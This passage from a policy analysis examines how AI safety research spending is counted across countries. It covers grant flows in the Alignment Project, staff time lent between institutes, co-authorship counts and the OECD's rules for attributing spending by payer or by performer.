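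The Alignment Project's rules make it hard to fill in a table like this from public records. The institute says funders pay the host organisation, which then pays any collaborators. A list of grants would therefore show the university in Toronto but might omit the £80,000 that went to Edinburgh.

The partners may not pool all their money either. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and issue its own funding agreement, so two projects in the same programme could have entirely different funders. OpenAI contributed 21% of the total, but its share could differ from 21% in all 60 awards.

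### Staff time, reviews and meetings

Governments also cooperate by lending staff, which is even harder to see in a budget. Several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and its members have run joint tests of AI models. Each institute pays its own employees, so the cost of their time is already in their country's budget.

For example, eight institutes might each assign two people to a joint test for three months. That is four person-years of work, or £600,000 if a person-year costs £150,000 with overheads. Britain's share would be £75,000, about 0.1% of the AI Security Institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26. An analyst who has counted all eight institutes' budgets would count the £600,000 twice by adding it, while one who has counted only labelled research grants would miss it.

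The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, raises similar problems. The AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, so the British government pays for that part. Experts from many other countries advise on the report. If Britain does not pay them, their universities or governments presumably cover their time, or they work unpaid in their own time. The report also mainly reviews existing research, so a strict count of research spending would probably exclude most of its cost.

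The Alignment Project also depends on unrecorded staff time. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and offered each one several weeks of help from a staff member. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals. Six of the project's seven advisers work for North American universities or Redwood Research, and the seventh works for Google DeepMind. If the institute does not pay them, foreign employers are contributing to a British-led programme without appearing on its list of funders.

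Applicants' time may cost more than any of this. If each of the 800 applications took five working days, together they took about 18 years of work. At £80,000 a year, that is roughly £1.5 million, more than 5% of the money on offer. Universities and other employers in 42 countries would have paid most of it. No announcement includes this time, though it's debatable whether it should count as research, since unsuccessful applicants may never do the work they proposed.

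The costs of meetings are split differently. Events such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety need money for flights, interpreters and a venue, and charities are a likely source because they already pay for workshops such as FAR.AI's.

A charity might spend £60,000 on a three-day meeting for 20 scientists. If each gives up five days including travel, their employers contribute 100 days of paid time. The charity's £60,000 can appear in a tally, probably as fieldbuilding or policy work rather than research, but the scientists' salaries will not. The meeting can also lead to a joint project between two universities that costs far more than the meeting. Each university will then pay for its own half, and that spending will have no obvious connection to the charity's grant.

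### Papers with authors in more than one country

Papers list where their authors work, so they can show collaborations that don't appear in budgets. The counts that analysts usually publish are less helpful for this. ETO counts a safety article once for every country with at least one author, so a paper by researchers in California, Oxford and Beijing adds one to each of the totals for the United States, Britain and China.

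For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors. Articles with authors from both countries are counted in both totals, so the number of separate articles can't be worked out from the totals alone. It could be anywhere from 11,829, if every article with a Chinese author also had an American one, to 18,601, if none did. If 10% of the articles with Chinese authors also had American authors, there would be about 677 joint articles and 17,924 separate ones.

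The totals for highly cited articles are also inconclusive. Added together, the totals for the ten countries with the most safety articles equal about 57% of all safety articles. The equivalent figure for highly cited articles is about 74%. More international collaboration on influential papers could explain the difference, because each joint paper is counted more than once. Alternatively, leading countries may produce a larger share of the influential papers, or ETO may have better information about who wrote them. To find out, an analyst would need to check the countries listed on each paper. ETO's Country Activity Tracker, which covers collaboration trends between countries, would be a sensible place to start.

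Even an exact count of joint papers would not show how the countries divided the cost. Suppose a paper has two American authors, one British author and one Chinese author. Dividing credit equally among the authors gives the United States half a paper and the other two countries a quarter each. But the Chinese group may have paid for all the computing, which could cost more than everyone's salaries. Acknowledgements would not settle the question, because habits of naming funders differ between countries. China could appear to have paid for most of a joint paper only because the Chinese authors named their funders more carefully.

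Counts of papers also assign each paper to the country where its researchers work, even if the money came from abroad. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects at Stanford, one on how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and one on the data AI agents need to reflect people's real preferences. Papers from these projects will normally count as American, even if the British government pays for them.

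This could noticeably affect Britain's position. ETO lists 2,471 safety articles with British authors over six years, about 410 a year. If 40 of the Alignment Project's 60 awards went to researchers outside Britain and each led to two papers without a British author, Britain's total would exclude all 80 papers, equal to about a fifth of its annual average.

### Counting by payer or by performer

The Frascati Manual, the OECD's handbook for official research statistics, has two rules for dividing research spending between countries. Its measure of government research budgets counts money by who pays, so it includes a government's payments to researchers abroad and to international research programmes. Its main measure of a country's total research spending counts money by who performs the research, so it includes foreign-funded work done within the country but excludes work the country pays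 for elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad (AI Security Institute, *Grants*). If half of the fund's £5 million went to foreign institutions, Britain's spending could correctly be reported as £5 million, counting by who funds the research, or £2.5 million, counting by where it is done. Under the second method, the other £2.5 million would count as research spending in other countries.

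Which rule to use depends on the question:

| Question | Better rule |
|---|---|
| Is a government or company spending as much as it promised? | Payer |
| How much safety research do a country's universities and laboratories do? | Performer |
| Would a country's research survive if foreign funders withdrew? | Both, to find how much of its work relies on foreign money |
| How much does the world spend? | Either, if every country uses the same one |

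The proposed one-third target is about what companies and governments pay, so OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project should count towards OpenAI's share even though researchers elsewhere do the work. A government that wants to know whether it has enough safety researchers at home should look at where the research takes place. Counting spending by who pays would mislead it if the total included large grants to Stanford.

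Neither rule shows who chose the research. OpenAI says its grant does not influence how the Alignment Project selects proposals, so the company can give a large sum and have little say over which projects receive it. Someone worried about companies' influence on safety research would need to read the funding agreements as well as the accounts.

Analysts can get the total wrong if they take each country's figure from whatever source is easiest to find. In the Toronto example, using payer figures for Britain and the United States and a performer figure for Canada gives £620,000 for a £400,000 project. Using performer figures for Britain and the United States and a payer figure for Canada gives £180,000. Each figure is accurate, so checking them one by one would not reveal the mistake.
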